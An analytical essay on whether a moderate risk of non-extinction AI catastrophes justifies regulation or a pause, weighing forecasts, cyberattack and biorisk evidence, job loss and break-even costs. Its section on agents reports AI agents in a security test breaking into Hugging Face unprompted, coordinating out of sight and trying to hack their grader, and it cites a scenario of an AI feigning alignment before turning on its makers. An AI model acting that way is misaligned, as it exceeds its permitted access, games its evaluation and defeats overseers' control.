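# The case for regulating and slowing AI when extinction is judged unlikely

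## The argument and how it differs from the case about extinction

The public usually hears the case for regulating AI and slowing its development as a case about human extinction, meaning the death of all humans. Some people who think extinction unlikely make a different case. They see a moderate probability of a catastrophe that would leave most people alive, such as an engineered epidemic or a war that began with a hacked power grid. They think that this alone justifies binding rules (requirements backed by law and penalties) and a slower pace across the industry. A catastrophe here is a very large harm short of extinction, such as mass deaths or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. A moderate probability is roughly 1 to 50 percent within about a decade, a range wide enough that people within it can disagree sharply about what to do.

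The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) summarized the position in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*: "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." P(doom) is AI industry slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Marcus was writing in September 2026, within a day of a public post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put that probability above 10 percent over the next decade. Marcus argues that humans live in too many places and are too resilient for machines to kill them all; people would fight back, take casualties and survive. He worries instead about pathogens designed with AI, wars that AI-written disinformation starts or worsens, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He sees no sign that anyone has these under control.

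He wants a pause on "building (or at least deploying)" AI that people cannot trust, and he wants such systems off the internet in the meantime. He would end the ban once the leading developers make their systems trustworthy. He sees no reason for a permanent ban, even on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Because he no longer believes the US government will act, he also calls on the public to boycott generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and code.

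Marcus objects that the machines are unreliable, not that they are too clever. Large language models, which power today's chatbots and agents, work by probabilities and sometimes go badly wrong without warning, whereas no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own. This objection applies better to accidents than to misuse. A model that faithfully followed every instruction would also obey someone who wanted a pathogen, so it would have to learn to refuse some requests too. Marcus's notion of trust includes alignment with human values, which presumably covers refusal, but the closest he comes to a test for ending the pause is "better answers", and a law would need a more precise one.

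Marcus had drawn the distinction behind that line earlier, in his 2023 post *p(doom)*. There he separated the chance of extinction from what he called p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills at least one percent of the world's population, or some 80 million people. By his own figure, Covid killed about one person in a thousand, a tenth of that threshold. In his example of such a catastrophe, which involves no superintelligence, criminals who have bet on a fall in share prices use AI to knock out the American power grid and internet, the US wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. At the time he was more afraid of mediocre AI in the wrong jobs, such as running military strategy or making hiring decisions that affect millions, than of AI smart enough to catch its own errors.

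Marcus moves between catastrophe and dystopia, which are not quite the same thing. A catastrophe, such as an incident that kills 80 million people, has a date and a death toll. The dystopia he describes elsewhere is slower. Insurers use flawed algorithms to deny people medical care, and the rich travel by helicopter to avoid the masses. AI need not lead there, he writes, but "left unregulated, it probably will". In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, from October 2026, Marcus (2026) added phishing, deepfake pornography, surveillance and a wave of computer break-ins that some called "Black October", but conceded that the effects on employment had been milder than some expected. "Catastrophe" is the better word for the slowdown argument, because the argument is easiest to test on harms that can be counted. Gradual harms may deserve their own laws, for reasons that don't depend on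 a forecast.

### Pauses, slowdowns and the models they cover

"Building (or at least deploying)" combines two different measures. One is a development pause, a temporary halt to training more capable systems. The best-known proposal for a pause is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. It called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, for at least six months. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the letter drew over 30,000 signatories.

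A deployment pause temporarily halts the release or use of certain systems, while developers may keep building them. It keeps a risky product away from customers and criminals, but it doesn't prevent an accident in the developer's own test environment, and developers can accumulate more capable models that they haven't released. A slowdown, or pacing, limits how fast capabilities advance without a full halt. One example is the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pacing the frontier.

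Most such proposals focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run or alter these models, and a deployment pause cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### The premises and what the objections attack

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

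1. Some large harms from AI have a moderate probability.
2. The people who decide how fast to build and release AI would not bear most of the loss.
3. A binding rule or a slowdown would cut the risk.
4. It would cost less than the loss it prevents.
5. Therefore governments should adopt it.

The loss in premise 4 is an expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the comparison is between a rule's cost and how much the rule reduces that loss.

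Doubts about forecasting apply to premise 1. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) complains that p(doom) figures have no data behind them. The same objection applies to estimates of catastrophe, but less strongly, because epidemics and attacks on infrastructure have precedents. Marcus answered such doubts in 2023 by saying that being unable to estimate a danger does not protect people from it. That is true, but it does not make the danger probable either, and an argument that relies on a moderate probability needs a positive reason to believe in it.

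Opponents attack premise 2 least. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to cause it. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus writes that AI companies want citizens "to absorb all the negative externalities" of their products while the companies pay nothing (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*). The premise is stronger for catastrophe than for extinction. A developer who expected to die along with everyone else would have a selfish reason to stop, but much less of one if they expected a blackout on another continent, followed by a lawsuit that would cost less than the profits.

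The objection about enforcement is directed at premise 3. A halt in America would achieve little if Chinese developers carry on, or if models already in circulation do the damage. Marcus replies that it is time to make a deal with China, but does not say how. A less familiar objection to the same premise is that AI protects as well as harms, so slowing the models down also slows the defenders. Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, gives a case from October 2026, when security experts used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the code behind about two-thirds of the web. If criminals had found them first, the damage might have been far worse.

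The objection about cost belongs to premise 4. Konstantine Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, would ask of any proposed rule what harm it is meant to prevent, what cost people will bear for that, and what side effects might follow. These are fair questions, but the answers will differ from rule to rule. A duty to test models before release might be justified even if a two-year halt to training is not, so nobody can establish premises 3 and 4 for regulation in general. The record of other technologies bears on both premises, since it is the main evidence on whether earlier rules reduced harm and what they cost.

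A reader might also accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Weiss-Blatt charges that philosophical thought experiments about doom have turned into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Lost liberty can be counted as a harm under premise 4, but people who treat liberty as a limit that no sum of expected losses overrides will not find the argument valid as it stands.

### Why extinction changes the arithmetic

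The more famous argument is that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. Counting the people who might otherwise have lived makes the loss so large that almost any reduction in the probability of extinction is worth almost any delay.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a modest version of the calculation that counts only living people. He finds that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent saves over eight million lives in expectation. How much a delay must lower the risk to be justified depends on how many lives are at stake. Suppose (the figure is invented) that delaying AI by a year causes a million deaths because new medicines arrive later. If only living people count, the delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, once it lowers the probability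 of extinction by more than about one in 8,000. If a trillion future people also count, the required reduction is about one in a million. With ten thousand trillion, it is about one in ten billion, which is too small to measure. For a catastrophe at Marcus's threshold of 80 million deaths, the same delay has to lower the probability by 1.25 percentage points.

The moderate argument has an advantage here because its supporters don't have to say how much a person who may never exist is worth, or trust a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the Harvard psychologist's scornful complaint that parts of the effective altruism movement went from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with supercomputers that host trillions of uploaded minds, adding "one dubious assumption after another". Even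 if that complaint is fair, it doesn't apply to a forecast about hospital networks. In *Big AI to humanity*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick (2026) makes a related point about policy. He thinks a catastrophe from a failure of alignment is much more likely than one from a malignant machine, and he finds science-fiction scenarios unhelpful because they show no path to realistic changes in the law.

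Some people who fear extinction, though, give it a substantial probability. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance between one in five and one in three. At those odds, the risk to people alive today is enough to make the case without counting future generations.

Unlike the case about extinction, the moderate argument can't treat the harm from delay as negligible. If a year's delay must achieve 1.25 points and a given rule achieves half a point, then on these numbers the rule does more harm than good, and its supporters have to admit that. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student whose comments Marcus included in the 2023 post, said that people with a higher p(doom) will accept harder sacrifices to reduce it. Someone with a very low p(doom), he added, might not want to restrict AI progress on that account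 but might want to regulate AI for other reasons. The moderate argument supplies other reasons, but they justify only a limited sacrifice.

Supporters who don't rely on extinction also give up the argument that nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. People can learn from a lesser catastrophe, so an opponent may propose waiting for the first serious accident and legislating then, as governments have often done with ships and medicines. A supporter has to reply that the first accident may be intolerably large, or that by then AI will be too deeply embedded for anyone to change course.

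### Where people stand

Steven Pinker is the hardest person to place. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that consumes human bodies to make paperclips, yet he grants in the subtitle that "the dangers of AI are real". His main argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a compelling reason to think the limit lies just short of human ability. Sceptics have a poor record on this question. Marcus once pointed to models that could not add one trophy to two, which their successors can do, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model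 has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids. The moderate argument depends less on this dispute than on Pinker's verdict about extinction, because more capable models give attackers more to work with, while models with uneven abilities still raise Marcus's worry about unreliable machines.

In November 2026 Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Other signers include Marcus; Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; and Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies by his online name, Beff Jezos, and as part of the movement to accelerate technology. The statement does not call for a law or a pause,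 which helps to explain how people with such different views could sign it, and it is weak evidence of what any of them wants from governments. Pinker's signature shows only that he distrusts one company's claims about safety. In a satirical letter, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) goes further and interprets both Pinker and Alexander as agreeing that AI is dangerous, needs regulation and should not be banned.

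Other critics object to the talk of extinction itself because it draws attention from harms already under way. *AI Risks* (2023) contrasts the end-of-the-world story with a "distressingly familiar vision of dystopia" in which racist policing and sexist hiring are built into machines. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products and minimises ordinary harms. Philip Ball also blames the industry for the story in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Zack Korman (2026), writing in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, thinks the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes mundane dangers like this one worse.

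Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but adds that nobody else is obliged to believe them. Sincerity settles the question of motive but not whether talk of extinction crowds other dangers out of the news, as Reed Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, fears it does with economic and social upheaval. Much of this camp could accept the moderate argument, which does not depend on believing in doom, although some would find a forecast of 80 million deaths nearly as remote as extinction from present harms, such as an insurer's algorithm refusing a patient's claim.

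Some opponents of a pause still think AI could do harm. *Should We Pause AI*, in City Journal, warns of "large-scale industrial accidents" from misuse, but also worries that dire warnings will halt a technology with immense promise. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, by the blogger segyges, argues for handling AI much like any other risky science and predicts that a moratorium would backfire, though it concedes that physical controls work less well where there is no equivalent of uranium to lock up. The other side also compares AI with ordinary technology. Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants AI regulated like any other technology and complains that governments too readily accept its course as inevitable (interviewed in Farrar 2026, *Harvard Expert*).

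The moderate argument is too weak for people who think extinction is likely. At Alexander's lower estimate of a one-in-five chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths among people now alive exceeds 1.6 billion. That is about twenty times the toll of an event at Marcus's threshold, even if that event were certain. People who think extinction is likely can support the same first steps as Marcus but disagree with him about when a pause should end. He would lift it once AI proved trustworthy. In "AI 2027", the scenario that Alexander co-wrote, the AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment before turning on them. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously will not accept a record of good behaviour as proof of safety.

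## Which harms are in question and how likely they are

The argument's first premise is that some large harms from AI are moderately likely. Its supporters usually mean cyberattacks, biological weapons, rapid job loss, or AI agents (models that use software tools to do long jobs on their own) that act outside their task. Some of these dangers are much easier to measure than others. Japan counts its data breaches every month. An epidemic caused by a biological weapon could kill far more people than a data breach, but the evidence about AI's role in such weapons consists almost entirely of tests and expert opinion.

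### Cyberattacks

The most useful numbers come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data within days of discovering it. In autumn 2026 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, released preliminary monthly counts for the first time. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") lists 166 such leaks reported in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) gives a total of only 1,256 reports for the whole previous fiscal year. The leaks between April and mid-October exposed some 260 million personal records, more than twice the population of Japan, so the total must include many people more than once.

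The number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports, because a contractor and the companies whose customer data it holds may each report the same leak, and one contractor can have many clients. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), from the Jiji news agency, describes a single November attack on a service called KARTE that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. The article also cites a private research firm's count of 52 breaches that month at providers of cloud services for businesses, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. However, the commission leaves out leaks that banks and telecoms firms report through other ministries.

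Its table doesn't mention AI either. *Double Trouble* attributes many of the breaches to attackers with AI tools but gives no number, so Japan's count shows only that leaks rose steeply while such tools were spreading. Most of the leaks were modest in size. Of the 830 in October, 588 affected 100,000 people or fewer, four affected more than ten million, and 197 affected a number that was still unknown.

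On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but gave no count (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts did not yet see attacks growing in step with the surge in software flaws that AI was uncovering. The increase may have come late in the autumn, or victims' reports may have taken weeks to reach the agency.

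The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their automated tools were easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is good news for well-run organisations, but there may be too few of them. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, complains that for decades "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap".

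In an alert that the JC Post reprinted as *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI described an open-source AI hacking tool that people with minimal technical skill use to attack many targets at once. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Thieves used the tool to take personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. A second FBI warning, issued on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reports campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement.

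The "super intelligence" in that title is ordinary AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a Trump executive order tells agencies to use the term. The FBI did not say which agencies the hackers had targeted or who was responsible, but the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, says it has responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools. Skinner adds that officials blame technical faults for most of November's widespread technology outages, so those should not be counted among the attacks.

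All this is far below hundreds of billions of dollars. The costliest cyberattack to date is probably NotPetya, Russian malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Larger figures come from models. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system and estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years. Such an attack wouldn't have to involve AI, but the exercise suggests that a loss in the hundreds of billions is possible.

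The NCSC judges it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. If the agency is using the standard scale of British intelligence assessments, that means 80 to 90 percent. But the forecast would come true if a gang used such malware to lock one water company out of its billing system, and an attack that cuts off power to millions of people must be much less likely.

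Officials at the agency also differ in emphasis about who will gain most from AI. In its annual report, the agency expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their networks and can change them. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer there, thinks attackers will benefit more at first because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Martin covered his warning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Both views can be right if attackers lead for a few years before defenders catch up, in which case the worst period is close.

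### Biological misuse

Nobody has publicly linked an epidemic to AI. The concern is what models can explain to someone who wants to cause one. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and some 30 governments support, noted in its February 2026 edition that several developers had added safeguards to new models during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI wrote that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding it, but both models are now far behind the best ones.

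An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried repeatedly to use biological weapons and failed. It later killed people with nerve gas.

In a trial of 153 novices reported in early 2026, the research group Active Site tested how far AI closes this gap. Some had access to models from mid-2025 and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the main series of laboratory tasks, against about 7 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

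The best probability estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with excellent records. The experts' median estimate of the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in a given year was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do that before 2030, but when the institute and its partners ran the test, they found that a model from April 2025 already had.

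If the higher rate held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14 percent, compared with 3 percent at the lower rate. The 11-point difference falls within the moderate range and is probably the best support for the first premise. But the rates are only the opinion of a few dozen people, many of whom work on biosecurity because the subject worries them, and who had just misjudged the pace of AI by years. A human-caused epidemic could also begin with a laboratory accident. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also low, at one eight-hundredth of the toll in Marcus's definition of catastrophe.

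Much larger tolls are possible. The 1918 influenza, a natural virus, killed about 50 million people by common estimates, when the world had fewer than two billion. That is more than the one percent of humanity that Marcus set as his threshold.

### AI agents acting outside their task

In July 2026 a group of AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have sought information on how OpenAI scored the test more than the answers.

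Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but the behaviour of OpenAI's agents alarmed him. He describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that same summer, mostly by basic means.

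Developers run these evaluations to see how well a model can hack, so we can learn little from the incidents about how often an agent that handles invoices would break into anything. The incidents do show that a test environment can fail to contain the model being tested.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the July agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and more as AI improved further. He wrote in September 2026, so that period runs from March to September 2027.

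The forecast is based on that one incident and on his belief that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He also assumes that developers might not correct the agents' behaviour in time. He doesn't explain how a swarm would get from one company's servers to the whole internet, or how he calculated the dollar figure. He gives no probability either, and a swarm that "could be capable" of something might never try it.

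The size of the loss is easier to accept than the date. NotPetya could not adapt to defences or pick its next target, and it still cost about $10 billion, so a swarm that can do both might plausibly do thirty times as much harm. The swarm is less likely to take control of the entire internet. Conficker, one of the largest botnets on record, infected millions of machines from 2008 onwards, and the internet kept working. Defenders would also fight back with AI of their own. As head of Anthropic, Amodei has seen systems and incident reports that outsiders have not, so his worry carries some weight, but hardly anyone else can check it, and he is asking governments to bind his competitors as well as his own company.

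### Rapid job loss

Amodei also gave the best-known warning about employment. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. US unemployment peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and last reached 20 percent in the 1930s.

Nothing of the kind has happened so far, and researchers disagree about whether AI has cost young people jobs at all. In an August 2026 paper, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since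 late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy.

The three bodies measured different things. If a firm stops recruiting graduates but keeps its existing staff, the change will show up at once in hiring figures but only slowly, if at all, in total employment. The French and American results are therefore both consistent with an early effect on newcomers. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every bad year for graduates. These studies describe a slow squeeze on one age group and can neither confirm nor rule out a sudden collapse later.

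Job loss also fits the definition of catastrophe less well than the other harms. If ten million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $600 billion in annual wages, but much of that money would reappear as higher profits and lower prices, whereas a blackout or an epidemic destroys wealth and lives. The unemployed would still be harmed, and governments might reasonably try taxes and benefits before slowing the technology. Anyone who wants to slow AI because of job loss has to argue that the losses would come too fast for such help to work.

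### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

Several groups have tried to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes from AI as a whole. The most careful attempt was a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, argued with one another for months. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, which reported the results in 2023, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

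The median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. Their estimates for extinction from AI were about 0.4 and 3 percent. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe several times as likely as extinction, which supports the distinction Marcus draws.

These forecasts give less support to the claim of a moderate probability within a decade. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' 12 percent comes to about 1.6 percent per decade and the superforecasters' 2 percent to about 0.3, so only the experts' figure reaches the bottom of the moderate range. The even spread is a simplification, and someone who expects the danger to peak soon would put much more of it in the next ten years. The tournament's threshold was also 10 percent of humanity, or some 800 million people. That is ten times the toll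 Marcus has in mind, and smaller disasters are presumably more likely.

The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress. When the institute checked their short-term predictions in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, which happened in July. The institute found no clear relation between people's short-term accuracy and how much they worried about 2100, and faster progress could also bring defences sooner, so the forecasters did not necessarily underestimate the danger too. The safest conclusion is that forecasts from 2022 are out of date.

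The institute's newer work covers narrower questions. It includes the biological study and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts since 2025. In the panel's first results, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car did in the last century. AI could become that important without causing a catastrophe.

AI researchers are more pessimistic than the tournament's forecasters. Alexander cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. In 2024 over half of them gave a chance of at least 10 percent to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People could survive permanent disempowerment, so the answers aren't probabilities of extinction. Skill in building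 AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. But so many researchers gave 10 percent or more that the claim "extinction is unlikely" is disputed, and supporters of the moderate argument can't present it as the consensus of the field.

Some of the dispute is about the word "unlikely". A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent thinks it unlikely in the everyday sense, but few people would board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The moderate argument is meant for people who put the chance of extinction well below that, perhaps at one percent or less.

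Prominent individuals' views span the whole range. Alexander lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, at between 10 and 50 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, at about 80 percent. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, spoke of even odds of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, isn't worried. Alexander chose most of these names to show that people outside the AI companies are afraid, so their views don't indicate average opinion.

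An event that kills everyone also kills more than 10 percent of humanity, so every forecast of catastrophe in the tournament includes the forecaster's chance of extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent must put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent or more. A high forecast of catastrophe therefore doesn't by itself show that disasters short of extinction are likely. Marcus combines a low p(doom) with a high chance of lesser disasters. That view needs separate evidence, and the best evidence for it is about particular harms.

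### What each estimate rests on

| Harm | What had happened by early December 2026 | Largest size proposed | Best probability estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 830 leaks reported in Japan in 16 days, AI's share unknown; a "marked rise" in Britain | $3.5 trillion over five years, in the Lloyd's scenario | "Highly likely" by 2028 that attackers use AI malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure; this is not a forecast of catastrophe | NCSC |
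| Biological misuse | No epidemic publicly linked to AI | Tens of millions of deaths, on the precedent of 1918 | 1.5 percent a year for a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, up from 0.3 percent | Median of 46 experts |
| Agents acting outside their task | Break-in at Hugging Face, with minimal damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure; "could" happen within 6 to 12 months | Amodei |
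| Rapid job loss | Signs of fewer jobs for young people in the US and France, no broad evidence in Canada | US unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | No figure; "could" happen within one to five years | Amodei |

Counts show that data leaks in Japan rose sharply in October 2026, and the employment studies measure changes that have already happened. The NCSC's forecast, the biological estimate, the tournament and the survey of researchers are based on expert judgement, and none of the probabilities of catastrophe is based on counts. The internet takeover and the jump in unemployment are guesses by one person, Amodei, who gives no probability for either.

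## Weighing a moderate chance of large losses against the cost of a rule

Rough as these probabilities are, anyone willing to accept one can work out the most that a rule may cost. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, with probability p₀ if there is no rule and p₁ if there is one. The rule lowers the expected loss from p₀ × L to p₁ × L, so it is worth the difference:

break-even cost = (p₀ − p₁) × L = d × L

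Here d is the cut in the probability of a loss, in percentage points. If a rule lowers the chance of losing $100 billion from 10 percent to 9 percent, then d is one point and the rule saves $1 billion on average. It is worth adopting if it costs no more than that.

The cost and the probability have to cover the same period. If a rule's expected benefit is $1 billion over a decade, it is worth adopting at a cost of up to $100 million a year, before any allowance for interest. Some rules reduce the loss without changing its probability. A law requiring hospitals to keep offline backups might not prevent any attacks, but it would reduce the damage they do. Cutting the loss by a quarter is worth as much as cutting its probability by a quarter.

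### Putting a price on deaths

L in the formula must be a sum of money, which is awkward when the loss consists of deaths. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death, and that total is the value of a statistical life in the group.

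That is also the current official American figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the update that took effect in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The department raises the figure with prices and real incomes. It was $9.1 million for 2012, $13.2 million for 2023 and $13.7 million for 2024. American agencies infer it mainly from how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work, while European agencies more often ask people directly.

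The number is useful but open to dispute. After experts objected, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The number also rises with income because poorer people have less to spend on safety, so analysts who count deaths worldwide usually use a much lower average. That average measures what people can afford, and readers who find it offensive can redo the calculation with a higher value.

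### Three illustrations

The probabilities and cuts in these three cases are invented.

The first is a cyberattack that would cost $500 billion and has a 20 percent chance of happening within a decade. A rule cuts that chance by a quarter, to 15 percent, so d is five percentage points. Five percent of $500 billion is $25 billion, which is the most the rule should cost over the ten years.

Suppose an epidemic would kill one million Americans, slightly fewer than Covid did. At $13 million per life, a little under the current official value, the loss is $13 trillion. If the epidemic has a 2 percent chance of happening and a rule cuts that chance by a quarter, d is half a percentage point and the break-even cost is $65 billion. At $14.2 million per life, it would be $71 billion. Neither figure includes the economic damage, which could be larger than the value of the lives lost.

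The last case is a catastrophe at Marcus's threshold of 80 million deaths worldwide, with the same 2 percent chance and the same cut. At a cautious $1 million a life, the loss is $80 trillion and the break-even cost is $400 billion. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 3.3 million Americans would die, and at the official US value of a life the rule would be worth about $235 billion to the United States alone.

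A duty to test models before release that cost the whole industry $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over the decade, would be worth its cost in all three cases. Suppose that an industry-wide pause in training costs $1 trillion, though the real figure needs a separate estimate. That is twice the entire loss from the cyberattack, so no reduction in the attack's probability could justify the pause. The epidemic could not justify it either, because removing the whole 2 percent risk would be worth only $260 billion. Only the prospect of 80 million deaths could justify the pause, and then only if it removed at least 1.25 of the two percentage points, or more than 60 percent of the risk.

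A short pause is unlikely to do that. If the risk is the same every year, a pause that eliminated all risk for one year would remove about a tenth of a decade's risk, a reduction worth $160 billion here. The pause would achieve more only if developers came out of it with safer models than they would otherwise have built.

A single rule can reduce several dangers at once. If testing makes models less useful to both hackers and would-be poisoners, its benefits add up, provided nobody counts the same deaths twice. A pause would also get credit for every danger it reduced, but it has to be compared with cheaper rules as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a $5 billion testing rule cuts the chance of the cyberattack by four percentage points and a $20 billion restriction cuts it by five. At $5 billion a point, the restriction is worth $25 billion, which is more than it costs. But a government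 that chose it over testing would spend an extra $15 billion to gain one more point, worth $5 billion.

### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman, then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, applied this calculation to the US government. They asked whether governments should spend more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations count for nothing. They included only events that kill at least five billion people, a far higher threshold than Marcus's.

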